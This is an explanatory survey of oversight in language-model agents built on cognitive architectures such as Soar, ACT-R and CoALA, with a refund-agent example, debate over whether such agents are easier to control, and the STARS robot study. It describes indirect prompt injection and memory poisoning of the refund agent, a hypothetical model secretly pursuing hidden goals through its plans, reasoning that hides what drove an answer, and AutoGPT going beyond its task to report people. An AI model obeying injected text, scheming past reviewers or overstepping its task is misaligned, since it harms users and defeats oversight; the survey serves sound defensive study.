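# Safety of Language-Model Agents Built on Cognitive Architectures

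## What a cognitive architecture around a language model is

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions, such as sending an email, querying a database or running code, and then carries them out. A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. On its own, it only turns one text into another and keeps nothing from one call to the next. The program around the model, called the scaffold, assembles its input, stores its memory, runs its tools and decides when to call it again.

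Many scaffolds have separate parts for memory, planning, perception and choice of action. Researchers in AI and psychology developed this division decades before language models and called it a cognitive architecture, meaning a fixed organisation of memories, processes and a control cycle within which an agent's knowledge produces behaviour. The division could make an agent safer or less safe. A person or a piece of code can inspect what one part passes to another and block it. But each part can also fail, and an attacker may be able to reach it, especially long-term memory. Which effect is larger depends on how the parts work together, which can be seen in detail in Soar and ACT-R, the two oldest architectures still in wide use.

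### Soar

Soar dates from the early 1980s. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes Soar's purpose as building general AI agents with abilities approaching those of people. Its users have put it into robots, computer games and large military-style simulations. A Soar agent has four kinds of memory. Working memory holds the current situation, including sensor readings, active goals and unfinished reasoning. Procedural memory holds skills as if-then rules, semantic memory holds facts, and episodic memory holds a record of past events.

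Behaviour comes from a decision cycle, the repeated loop in which an agent takes in observations, proposes and evaluates actions, selects one and carries it out. Soar's name for an action is an operator, which can be anything from adding two numbers to driving a robot forward. One cycle runs as follows:

1. Input: Soar copies new data from the sensors and from memory retrievals into working memory.
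2. Proposal and evaluation: every rule that matches working memory fires, in parallel. Some rules propose operators. Others add preferences, for instance that one operator is better than another or that Soar should reject a third. If the situation changes and a proposing rule no longer matches, its proposal disappears.
3. Selection: once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure reads the preferences and picks one operator.
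4. Application: the rules for that operator change working memory or write a command for the motor system.
5. Output: Soar sends the command.

The Soar manual illustrates this with three blocks, A, B and C, that lie on a table and must be stacked with A on top and C at the bottom. Each block can go onto either of the others, so the rules propose six operators. The preferences in the sample program allow a random choice among them, so Soar picks one at random.

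Soar reaches an impasse when the cycle cannot finish. The rules may propose no operator, the preferences may not settle the choice, or Soar may lack the rules to apply the operator it has chosen. Soar then opens a substate, a separate workspace in which the same cycle runs on the problem of resolving the impasse, for example by working out where each candidate move would lead. When the substate yields a result, Soar traces back through the rules that produced it to find which facts in the original situation the result depended on, and writes a new rule with those facts as conditions. This process is called chunking. The next time the same situation comes up, the new rule fires and no impasse arises.

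Some details of Soar matter for oversight. A substate has no sensors or motors of its own. Its commands must pass through the top-level state so that, in Laird's words, "all interaction with the outside world can be monitored" there. Values learned from reward influence a choice only where the other preferences leave it open, so a hand-written rule against collisions still applies whatever the agent learns. Soar also stores a snapshot of the top-level state after every decision, and Laird lists debugging a past course of action as one use for these snapshots. However, they leave out the substates, where the harder deliberation happens.

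### ACT-R

ACT-R, short for Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational, grew out of a 1973 model of human memory and is mainly used to explain and predict what people do. *ACT-R* (Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury, 2019) gives the example of a driving model. Its builder wrote down what a driver knows about lanes, cars and turns, loaded this into ACT-R and connected it to a car simulator. The model then predicted when a driver would turn or stop and which brain regions would be active. With added knowledge of how to dial a telephone, it could also predict how much dialling disturbs driving.

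*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes an architecture with a narrower cycle than Soar's. It has separate modules for functions such as vision, hand movement, factual memory and the current goal. A module may do a lot of processing internally, but the rest of the system can read only its buffer, which holds a single item. On each cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds, the system compares if-then rules, called productions, with the contents of all the buffers and fires one that matches. That production changes the buffers or sends a module a request, such as to retrieve a memory or press a key.

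ACT-R selects a production based on how well it matches and on its utility, a running estimate of the reward that has followed its use. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, notes that the two systems also learn new rules at different speeds. ACT-R merges two productions that fire in sequence, but the merged rule starts with low utility and replaces the originals only after repetition. Soar can use a learned rule immediately, so a bad rule would start to affect behavior sooner in Soar than in ACT-R.

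Both architectures maintain what Laird calls a wall between the agent's knowledge and the numbers that govern how the agent uses it, such as the utility of a rule or the activation of a memory (a measure of how recently and how often the agent has used it). The agent's reasoning cannot read or set these numbers and can only change them indirectly, for instance by rehearsing a memory. A language model has no such built-in separation, since it receives its owner's orders, its own old notes and a stranger's email all as text.

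### CoALA: the same parts around a language model

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies the older designs to language models in a framework called CoALA. It starts from an analogy with early production systems, whose rules rewrote strings, for example by replacing XYZ with XWZ wherever it occurred. Similarly, a language model takes a prompt *X* and produces *X* followed by a continuation *Y*, with probability *P*(*Y* | *X*). If a model is a kind of probabilistic production system, the controls that researchers built around productions may be useful around models too. A drawback of using a language model is that nobody can read rules off its billions of parameters the way a person can read a production.

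CoALA keeps Soar's four memories and adapts them:

- Working memory is the information available in the current cycle. In practice this is largely the text in the model's context window, the stretch of text that the model can take in at one call. Sumers and colleagues define it more broadly, as data that persist across calls and from which the scaffold builds each prompt.
- Episodic memory stores past events, such as earlier conversations.
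- Semantic memory stores facts about the world and about the agent itself.
- Procedural memory stores instructions and skills for doing things. Part of it sits in the model's weights and part in the agent's code, including its prompt templates.

An agent's actions are external or internal. External actions affect the outside world, such as sending a message to a person, clicking on a website or moving a robot arm. Internal actions operate on the agent's memories. Retrieval reads from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the language model to update working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. In each cycle, the agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them, and either selects one to execute or rejects them all and proposes again. The selected action is either an external action or a write to long-term memory, so a designer can put the same checks before saving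 a note as before sending an email.

Real agents often implement only part of this architecture, and a check cannot be placed in a stage the agent lacks. ReAct, an early and influential design, reasons once and then acts, with no evaluation or selection stage. SayCan, a kitchen robot, uses a language model to help score a fixed list of 551 skills and has no internal actions. Sumers and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most work still stopped at proposing a single action.

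Sumers and colleagues say little about safety. They call writing to procedural memory "significantly riskier" than writing to the other stores, because it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. They also advise designers to set read and write rights for each memory separately. For example, a shopping assistant might read and write its record of past customer interactions but only read the inventory and its own code. This advice is sensible, but they do not test whether an agent laid out this way behaves more safely. They show only that a range of existing agents fit their scheme.

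### Descent and resemblance

Unlike CoALA, most agents don't identify the older architectures they draw on, and similar terms can refer to quite different mechanisms. "Memory" may mean a searchable store in one product and a saved checkpoint in another. To clarify these differences, *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older architectures with eight general agent frameworks and 42 more specialised systems, mechanism by mechanism. For each mechanism, Fan and Lan recorded, among other things, what state it uses, what triggers it, what it controls, what happens when it fails and whether it learns. They rated each match on two independent scales.

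A four-grade scale rates the evidence that a mechanism in a modern system descends from an older cognitive architecture. At E1, the modern system's developers name the older architecture as their source for the mechanism. At E2, the modern system has a corresponding structure of state and control. At E3, it solves the same problem with a different internal organisation, and at E4, the layouts look alike but nothing suggests a transfer. PALADIN, a system that sorts tool errors into types and looks up a recovery for each, rates E3 against Soar. The type of failure decides what happens next in PALADIN, as it does in a Soar impasse, but PALADIN does not open a protected substate as Soar does.

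Depth of implementation is graded from D0 to D4. D0 is a shared label, D1 is a function that other code can call, and D2 is an explicit stored state. D3 requires a trigger that makes the mechanism act, and D4 requires that experience change how the mechanism later acts. KnowNo, a robot planner that asks a person for help when its uncertainty is too high, is an example of D3.

Nine of the ten older families have a deep modern counterpart (D3 or D4), but only one has a counterpart with documented descent (E1). That family is the belief-desire-intention agents, which keep explicit records of their beliefs, desires and commitments. Soar's relatives show the usual pattern. Separate modern systems diagnose failures, branch off a protected copy of the execution, or learn from failed attempts, but Fan and Lan found none that joins these steps as Soar does. Soar moves from a typed impasse through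 a protected substate to a rule that records when the solution applies. Fan and Lan argue that without this sequence, an attempted recovery can change the agent's state before the diagnosis is confirmed.

Fan and Lan call their ratings provisional. A single coder assigned them, and the planned independent second coding had not taken place. Fan and Lan also rate one match inconsistently. They use the match between AIOS, an operating-system layer for agents, and EPIC, an older model of human perception and action, as the example of E4 in their definitions, but list it as E3 in their results. The ratings can't show what percentage of today's agents falls into each category, because the collection stops at 26 July 2026 and each rating describes the deepest case found. The rarity of E1 is probably the most reliable finding, since it mostly depends on whether a paper names its source.

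If many more agents resemble cognitive architectures than are derived from them, a definition based on origin would leave out most of the agents that people use. An agent therefore counts here if it has tools, a memory that outlasts the session, and a loop that chooses among actions, whether or not its makers drew on cognitive science. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and a language model connected to Soar both qualify.

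### A refund request, step by step

The parts of an architecture might give someone who oversees an agent control points and audit points. A control point is a place where code or a person can inspect something and block or change it before it takes effect. An audit point is a place that leaves a record someone can later use to work out what caused an action. One place can be both, but a filter that drops messages without recording them is only a control point, and a log that nobody opens until the next morning is only an audit point.

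Take an invented case. A customer writes to an online shop that her kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her £45 back. The scaffold of the shop's agent puts the email into working memory, fetches the order from semantic memory and her earlier messages from episodic memory, and adds the shop's refund instructions from procedural memory. The model proposes a full refund, a request for a photo, or a handover to an employee. After an evaluation the agent selects the refund, calls the payment service and saves a note on the case. Each step has room for both kinds of point:

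| Step | Possible control point | Who or what enforces it | Possible audit point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Label the email with its provenance, the recorded origin of a piece of information (here, an outside sender) | Scaffold code | Copy of the original email |
| Retrieval | Release only orders that belong to this customer | Access rights in the order database | List of entries the agent read |
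| Proposal | Tell the model to propose only what the refund rules allow | The model, with no guarantee | Full prompt and the model's proposals |
| Evaluation | Compare the amount with the price paid, and the date with the refund period | Scaffold code, or less reliably a second model | Result of each comparison |
| Selection | Human approval: the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts, here for any refund above £30 | The scaffold, which waits, and an employee, who decides | Who decided, when, and what the screen showed |
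| Execution | Refund only to the card that paid, up to a daily limit | The payment service | The service's own transaction record |
| Learning | Allow notes on cases but no changes to the refund instructions | Write permissions on each memory | Old and new entry, with provenance |

These points differ greatly in strength. The model may not follow an instruction in the prompt, whereas a limit at the payment service holds even if everything before it has gone wrong. Fan and Lan similarly describe the gap between D2 and D3 as often a matter of authority, since a stored field that reads "limit £30" has no effect until some trigger acts on it. They propose an explicit division in which the model produces a proposal *p* and a separate governor *G* then selects an authorised action *a* = *G*(*x*, *p*). Here *x* is the state that the runtime keeps outside the model, including the current goal, the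 memory and the remaining budget. They observe that in current frameworks this governor often stays implicit in application code, or another model call does its job. That second model call may have the same weaknesses as the one it checks.

### Two attacks that use the architecture

The customer's email can also carry an attack. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in outside content, such as an email or a web page, and the agent reads and follows them. The refund email might contain, below the complaint, an instruction to pay the money into a different account. The attacker doesn't need access as a user, because the scaffold carries the text into working memory, where the model cannot reliably tell instructions from information. In this example, the rule that refunds go only to the original card would stop the attack even if the model followed the instruction.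 An attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack reaches its goal, is therefore of little use unless the reader knows what the goal was. A study that counts every hostile action the model proposes will report a higher rate than one that counts only completed payments.

Memory poisoning works more slowly. The attacker gets false or hostile content into an agent's long-term memory so that it influences later sessions. Suppose the email falsely says that the shop has agreed to refund this customer without photos from now on, and the agent includes this in its note on the case. A month later, the agent retrieves the note while handling a new complaint. The claim now looks like the shop's own record, unless the scaffold stored its source with it. The new email may be harmless, so a filter on incoming mail finds nothing, and an investigator who has only that day's log will not find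 the cause. Sumers and colleagues distinguish an agent's memory from its environment by who controls the store. A copy of Wikipedia that only the agent can edit counts as memory, while the live site, which anyone can edit, counts as environment. The shop's case notes count as memory because only the agent writes them, yet anyone who can email the shop can influence what they contain.

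## The argument that such agents are easier to oversee, and the replies

The false refund note in the shop's memory is dangerous, but it is written in English, so an employee could read and delete it. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on this kind of readability in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), where they argue that agents built around language models make people much less likely to lose control of an artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean an agent that can form and pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals.

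### Goals and beliefs as readable text

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 using GPT-3.5. Each resident starts with a written backstory, and the scaffold adds the resident's observations to a running memory in plain sentences. The model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which is also stored in the memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call the stored sentences beliefs, desires and plans, although their argument only needs the agent to behave as if it had such states. The argument relies on the scaffold using each sentence in a particular role. The scaffold puts the goal and the relevant memories into the prompt from which the model writes the next plan. They argue that this design eases three known problems with trained AI systems.

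One problem is reward misspecification, where the reward maximised in training doesn't match what the designers want. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the brick over instead. A language agent doesn't need such a formula, because its owner can write the goal in English and the model does not classify flipping the brick as stacking it.

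Another problem is goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that happened to fit its training. Researchers trained agents to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When keys became plentiful, the agents treated collecting them as a goal in itself. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, a language agent that knows what the keys are for will stop collecting them once it has enough.

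The remaining problem is opacity. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that nobody can read the network inside a language agent. But they argue that people explain each other's actions by beliefs and desires, without reading neurons, and that an overseer could do the same with an agent by reading its stored goal and plan.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a readable goal to a correct one. The model that interprets the goal is a product of training, and the paper includes an example of how training can go wrong. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to answer harmless questions helpfully, also explained how to steal without getting caught. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count this as goal misgeneralisation, but an agent built on such a model could have a harmless written goal and still act on the habit it learned in training. English is also ambiguous. *Scaffolded LLMs* (2023), an essay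 that responds to their argument, recounts Dan Neidle's report about AutoGPT, an early open-source agent. Neidle asked it to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, and it went on to try to report them to the UK tax authority.

### How much safer?

To put a number on the benefit, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from a 2021 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith. It multiplies the probabilities of four steps, each conditional on the steps before it and on somebody building AGI. They say that language agents reduce two of these "very substantially" and one "moderately", and work through two readings of those words:

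| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Small reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that avoids seeking power is much harder to build than AGI that doesn't | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
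| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

They describe the overall effect as roughly one order of magnitude, but in their examples the risk falls by a factor of 200 and a factor of 5. The difference between these two factors comes entirely from how one reads two adverbs. The reductions also depend on a forecast that developers will choose language agents over other designs. The table is therefore best read as an illustration of how the argument works, not as evidence for it.

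### Their answers to objections

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model, GPT-10, that has developed its own goals. If asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly serves those goals. They think this is unlikely because nobody tells the model that its output drives an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and no information about which answers would steer the agent. The model's weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so a scheme that lasted over many calls would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them.

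As further protection, an older model such as GPT-4 could grade each plan for danger, or the scaffold could act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. Ten copies offer less protection than ten independent models would, because they have the same weights. *Scaffolded LLMs* warns that language models will probably make highly correlated errors, and that the problem is worse when the error checker is also a language model.

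Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues on written reasoning. A hint in the prompt could bias the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and the models then wrote justifications that never mentioned the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that an agent's prompts would not contain such hints, and that GPT-4 did not make the error when they tried it, though they give no figures for this test. Their point about prompts seems wrong for most real agents, whose prompts contain emails, web pages and users' opinions.

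Two other answers concede more. If agents trained by trial and error prove better at tasks that need practice, designers could add modules trained that way for narrow jobs. A language agent mining the seabed might carry on after meeting an unknown intelligent species, but so might a person, and the agent would at least write down its reasons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also accept that building no agents at all may be safer. They recommend only that those who do build agents build this kind.

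### Designs with a built-in reviewer

Seth Herd came to a similar view from cognitive science, after years of studying how the brain controls its own thinking. He used the name "language model cognitive architectures" for programs that give a model abilities it lacks alone, such as remembering past events, setting subgoals and noticing failure. In *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023), Herd recommends giving separate instances of the model different roles. One might draft a plan and another review it before the agent acts. If the reviewer predicts too much harm, the agent drops the action or asks a person. Herd would add this review to other measures, including safety training for the model and written safety goals. He expects developers to adopt these measures voluntarily because they cost little.

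In the comments on *Scaffolded LLMs*, Herd agrees that readable reasoning does not guarantee safety, but argues that calling the model without the earlier calls in its context makes it hard for a hidden character to persist from one step to the next. He still put the chance of failure at a "vague 50%". A fresh context keeps the reviewer from being swayed by the planner's reasoning, but the two instances still share the same weights.

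Other researchers proposed "safety-first" cognitive architectures, designed for oversight from the start. In Eric Drexler's 2022 open agency model, separate AI systems or people propose plans, choose among them, carry them out and assess the results, so no single system controls the whole sequence. The company Conjecture proposed combining many models of limited, roughly human ability instead of relying on one very capable model. In 2023 these were still designs and research programmes.

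*Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (Shapiro, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed layout of this period. Its design, ACE, has six layers. The top one, the Aspirational Layer, holds a written constitution with three universal aims (reduce suffering, increase prosperity, increase understanding), a supporting text such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the agent's own mission. The five layers below it respectively set strategy, track what the agent can and cannot do, write a project plan, pick the next task and carry it out. Orders pass down through the layers, with reports passing back up. In one example, a household robot called Jeeves has the mission of serving its family, but politely declines an order that conflicts with the universal aims.

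The ethical layer at the top of ACE is a weak control because of its position. It sends its judgements only to the strategy layer, four steps away from any action, and receives its information through that same layer. Lower layers pass up only what is significant, so if the layer that picks tasks fails to detect a moral problem, it will not report it. A check between the last layer and the outside world would catch more. Shapiro and colleagues also write that the top layer can directly control every other layer, which conflicts with these restrictions. Their evidence consists of two imagined uses, Jeeves and a character in the game *The Sims 4*, plus a plan for future tests, and they state that nobody had yet implemented the full design.

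None of this work from 2023 measured whether the architecture made an agent safer. Smallville showed that the layout can produce coherent behaviour over a simulated day, but that doesn't show that it makes agents safer.

### The written text may not drive the action

A model can write one thing and do another, or write a sensible reason that played no part in its choice. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) cites a study by Bouzenia and Pradel that compared the written thoughts of three coding agents with the actions that followed. Thought and action were misaligned in only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, but these mismatches correlated strongly with failure. If mismatches occurred independently, a 40-step run would have an 18% to 86% chance of containing at least one. Even when thought and action match, this doesn't prove that the thought guided the action, because the model might have taken the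 same action anyway.

Text can mislead without any deception. *Scaffolded LLMs* points to "glitch tokens", strings that made some GPT-3 models respond in ways no reader would expect. It adds that newer models don't have these particular faults. The essay also reports a search for innocent-looking phrases that would make a simple agent misbehave. The search found none, but it lasted only a few hours and can't settle much.

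The best reply is that an overseer can do without a complete account of the model's reasoning, as long as they know that the plan is acceptable and that each action matches it. Checks in code, like those on the shop's refunds, work well for payments, where the harm is visible in the action itself, but less well for software, where a harmful change can look almost the same as a useful one.

### Training can move control into the weights

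Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right that a model's weights normally stay fixed while an agent runs, but developers can change them between versions. A developer can record thousands of runs inside the scaffold, score the results and adjust the weights to make high-scoring runs more likely. This brings back the numerical reward that plain-language goals were supposed to replace. If the shop trained its refund agent on how quickly customers close their complaints, the model might learn to approve doubtful claims even though the refund instructions in the agent's memory had not changed. This training could also teach the model how its scaffold works, including which notes come back later and which plans the reviewer rejects. That would weaken the answer about GPT-10, which relied largely on the model lacking this information.

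Two replies have some force. First, limits outside the model, such as those set by the payment service, stay in place however much the model is trained. Second, developers can choose to improve the text and tools instead of the model. Shapiro and colleagues prefer a written constitution partly because training values into a model may give it hidden goals that differ from the intended ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest keeping the model at GPT-4's level of ability and giving it better memory and tools.

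That restraint can make an agent less reliable. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) describes building a small coding agent called Ark, at first with two open-weight models that ran locally. They did poorly at following the scaffold's response format and producing reliable code changes, so Valente switched to a commercial model, gpt-5.4-mini. A scaffold helps little if the model can't follow its rules, and developers with this problem will usually want a more capable model.

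### Anyone can build a less careful scaffold

*Scaffolded LLMs* argues that open-source development will favour capable agents over safe ones, because changing a prompt takes little skill and people copy the versions that get the most done. It adds that an agent can more easily modify its own parts when they are separate and readable. Ark shows how easy it has become to build such an agent. It has 1,471 lines of code, almost all written by another coding agent, and its main loop takes up 18 of them. Ark has the user approve every code change, but anyone who finds this annoying could remove the step more easily than Valente added it.

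Herd calls the prospect of open-source development "frightening" but thinks the advantages for oversight outweigh it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect governments, companies and consumers to prefer systems they can understand. The little evidence available does not clearly support this expectation. Of the 13 open-source coding agents that Rombaut examined, OpenCode had the most stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, at 135,000, and it runs commands directly on the user's machine. Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent, runs them in a sandbox and had 72,000. Stars measure interest, and people choose tools for many reasons, but an agent evidently did not need stricter isolation to be popular.

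A better answer is to narrow the claim to careful operators, who can oversee their own agents even when other developers build theirs carelessly. Carelessly built agents still count against the figures of 0.05% and 1.9%, which depend on what developers everywhere build.

### How closely do current coding agents fit?

Coding agents are a good test because they are widely used and researchers can read the source code of many of them. Valente compared Ark with Codex CLI and OpenCode in August 2026 and found that all three use the same control structure, a simple loop that the model controls. In Ark, the scaffold sends the model the task, the project's instructions, a summary of progress and the four most recent steps. The model returns a brief thought and one action. The scaffold runs the action, records the output and calls the model again, until the model decides it has finished or reaches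 a limit on rounds.

The agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it appears, because Valente took the entries for Codex CLI and OpenCode from Rombaut's study and built Ark to follow the same ReAct pattern. However, Rombaut's larger sample supports the same conclusion. The model drives the loop in nine of the 13 agents, the scaffold sets the order of work in two, and the user does so in one. The last agent, Prometheus, is a hybrid. Its model chooses tools within each stage, while the scaffold controls when the agent moves to the next stage, for instance by checking whether it has reproduced the bug.

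These agents partly match the philosophers' picture. The task and the record of what the agent has read and done are in plain language. But Ark has no stored plan that a person could inspect before work begins. Its memory mainly keeps each tool call and its output, and Valente does not list the written thought among the things that go into the next prompt. A thought in Ark can influence the action written directly after it, but then remains only in the log. Smallville's scaffold, by contrast, feeds plans back to the model, so they affect what its agents do later.

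The assumption that the model has no information about its role in an agent is false. Ark's instructions begin by describing the model as a coding assistant, then list the actions it can take. Valente recommends this for coding agents in general, since a model can hardly choose tools that haven't been described to it.

The three agents differ more in what surrounds the loop:

| | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Ark |
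|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | Sandbox | User's own system | User's own system, on a copy of the project |
| When the history gets too long | A model summarises it | A model summarises it | The scaffold drops the oldest steps |
| Use of other models | One assesses the risk of certain actions | Different models for different roles | None |
| Memory between sessions | Selected information | Full session | None |

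Much of the practical safety comes from the software around the model. Ark restricts which files the model can reach, runs the tests with a fixed command, checks that each change is well formed and logs every exchange with the model. Codex CLI uses a model to assess risk, which resembles Herd's reviewer. Most of these measures would work equally well if the model's written thoughts were meaningless.

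They don't guarantee correct work, though. Ark attempted ten small programming tasks once each and solved eight. In both failures, its change passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones. In one of them, the goal was readable, but Ark renamed a function and missed some of the places that used the old name.

Some existing agents are closer to the philosophers' picture. Agentless, one of the two agents in which the scaffold sets the order of steps, runs ten fixed stages and saves each result as a file that a person could inspect. Rombaut reports that its developers found it could match or beat more autonomous agents on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems. Giving the scaffold more control therefore need not make an agent worse at its task, although most developers have given it less.

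### What the argument predicts

The argument leads to several predictions that experiments could check:

1. If researchers change a stored goal or belief and keep everything else the same, the agent's actions should change to match. If they don't, the text isn't driving the behaviour.
2. People who read an agent's goals, memories and plans should predict its next action better than people who see only its past actions. They should also be better at spotting a hidden aim that the experimenters have planted.
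3. With the same model, tools and tasks, an agent with separate goals and plans should cause less harm than one with a simple loop, and it should not achieve this by refusing or failing more of the harmless tasks.
4. If ignorance of the scaffold is what keeps a model honest, telling it that its output drives an agent should produce more misleading plans. If this makes no difference, the answer about GPT-10 loses much of its force.
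5. The results of the first two tests should hold up after developers train the model inside the scaffold. If the stored text stays the same but predicts the agent's actions less well, control has moved into the weights.

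## A Soar robot that checks a language model's proposals

In most current coding agents, the language model decides what to do next and the scaffold carries it out. Researchers at the Center for Integrated Cognition in Ann Arbor, Michigan, built a robot that is controlled by Soar instead. Soar calls a language model only when the robot doesn't know what a task requires, and it tests the model's answers before using any of them. Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2023) describe the method, called STARS (Search Tree, Analyze and Repair, and Selection), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*.

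The robot learns household and office tasks by instruction. Originally, a person had to state the goal for each object, such as that the can should end up in the recycling bin. With STARS, the language model supplies this sentence, and the rest of the process stays the same. The robot plans its own actions, so the model never sends a command to its arm, and Soar stores the solution as rules.

A usable answer must be in language the robot can parse, refer to things it can see, and require only actions it can physically perform. Kirk and colleagues call such an answer viable. The answer should also match what the particular user wants, which the robot cannot check alone.

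### One mug, thirteen proposals

Suppose the user has told the robot to tidy the kitchen, and it sees a mug in the dish rack.

1. Gather: the agent fills a prompt template with the task, its location, the mug and two solved examples from other tasks. GPT-3's first answer is that the mug should be in the dishwasher and the dishwasher turned on. Wherever GPT-3 gave its chosen word or word fragment a probability below 90%, the agent also continues the sentence from each alternative above 5%. After "the mug is in the", for instance, "dish" had 48%, "cup" 27% and "cabinet" 21%. The search yields 13 candidate goals.
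2. Analyse: the agent simulates using each candidate, with the same parser and object knowledge that it uses in real tasks. Four pass. Of the other nine, four make no sense to the parser, one contains the unknown word "started", and one mentions a cabinet, which the robot cannot see in this kitchen. The last three conflict with what the robot knows about dish racks, for example that it can't pick one up.
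3. Repair: the agent returns a failed answer to GPT-3 with the reason, such as "No. Cannot see a cabinet." New answers go through the same analysis, and the agent gives up after two rounds of repair. Here the repairs add two viable goals, putting the mug in a closed drawer and leaving it in the dish rack.
4. Select: GPT-4 receives the six viable goals as a numbered list and picks one. It chooses the cupboard, with the door closed.
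5. Ask: if human oversight is on, the robot asks the user whether this is the goal. After a "no", GPT-4 selects again from the remaining goals. If the user rejects five, or the list runs out, the user has to describe the goal.

The analysis usefully records a specific reason for rejecting each rejected goal. But one repair also produced a bad candidate, a goal that was already met because the mug was in the dish rack. A robot with that goal would have done nothing. The goal had the highest average probability of the six, so a robot that relied on GPT-3's probabilities would have chosen it.

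### Completion rates with and without a person

Kirk and colleagues tested the robot in a simulated kitchen and office, on three tasks involving 58 objects. They measured the share of final conditions that matched the user's preferences, such as the milk being in the refrigerator and the refrigerator door being closed. The kitchen task had 40 conditions, the groceries task had 18 and the office task had 14.

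| Method | Tidy kitchen | Store groceries | Organise office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompting method, most probable answer | 52.5% | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| Search tree, most probable answer | 50.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| Search tree, GPT-4 selects | 40.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| Search tree with analysis and repair, most probable viable answer | 77.5% | 77.8% | 64.3% |
| Full STARS | 77.5% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
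| Full STARS with human oversight | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier method, in which a Soar office robot combined a language model with human instruction and its own planning.

Asking GPT-4 to choose among unchecked candidates didn't help, and in the kitchen it made the results worse. Once the agent had removed the unusable goals, the same selection step raised the office score from 64% to 93%. This matters for designs in which one model reviews another's plan, because the most helpful reviewer here was a program that had information the model lacked about what was in the room and what the robot could lift.

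The samples are small. In the office task, one object in the wrong place lowers the score by seven percentage points. Kirk and colleagues ran most conditions only once, but they ran full STARS ten times on each task, and its scores varied little, with standard deviations of about two points.

The 100% result is less impressive than it seems, because a user who rejects every suggestion then states the right goal. The earlier method also reached 100% with oversight. STARS reduced the user's work, from 403 words to 127 in the kitchen. Most of those 127 words were the opening instructions, and after that the user only answered yes or no, 51 times. But the robot used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

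GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. More than 70% of GPT-3's answers for the kitchen and 85% of its answers for the office were not viable. A current model would probably do much better, leaving the analysis fewer bad answers to catch. But even a better model would lack information about a particular user's home, such as where they keep the cereal.

### Feasible goals that nobody wants

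In the kitchen, every goal the robot used was one that some user might reasonably have wanted, but nine of the 40 conditions were wrong. Most of these errors occurred because the robot could not tell a clean mug from a dirty one. The experiment counted dishes on the table or counter as dirty, so putting such a mug in the cupboard was feasible but wrong. When the researchers gave GPT-4 three sentences of background, including one about dirty dishes, the score rose to 92.5%.

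A harmful goal could pass in the same way. If the robot can see a bottle of bleach, pick it up and open the refrigerator, then "the bleach is in the refrigerator" is a viable goal. The analysis does not check whether a goal is dangerous. A designer could add a Soar rule against storing chemicals with food, but would have to anticipate the danger first. Kirk and colleagues accept this limit and say human oversight is necessary because a language model can give unsafe or biased answers.

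The experiment doesn't show how well a person would check the suggestions, because its user had fixed preferences and never got tired. With the groceries, 15 of 16 suggestions were right, and someone who has approved 15 good suggestions may well approve a bad one without reading it.

The robot also asks only once per object. After a success, Soar keeps what it has learned, and when asked a second time to tidy the kitchen, the robot finished the whole task without calling the model or asking about any goal. This is efficient if the first answer was right, but the robot would repeat a mistake just as reliably if the user had approved it or nobody had checked it.

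### The price in hand-built knowledge

The checks work because people gave the robot a parser, a vocabulary and a list of what it can do with each kind of object. A table is a surface, for example, and a cupboard is a container that opens and closes. Gaps in this knowledge lead the robot to reject sensible goals. It rejected "the mug is in the cupboard and the dish rack is empty" because it applied "empty" only to things that hold liquid.

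In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) write that robots taught by instruction understand too little language to work with users who aren't experts. *From Language to Action* (2026) argues more broadly that classical architectures are hard to move to a different robot because they need so much engineered knowledge and so many dedicated components. It explores using a language model as the core of the robot's architecture, the role Soar has in STARS. This reduces the engineering work, but a language model then both makes and judges the proposals.

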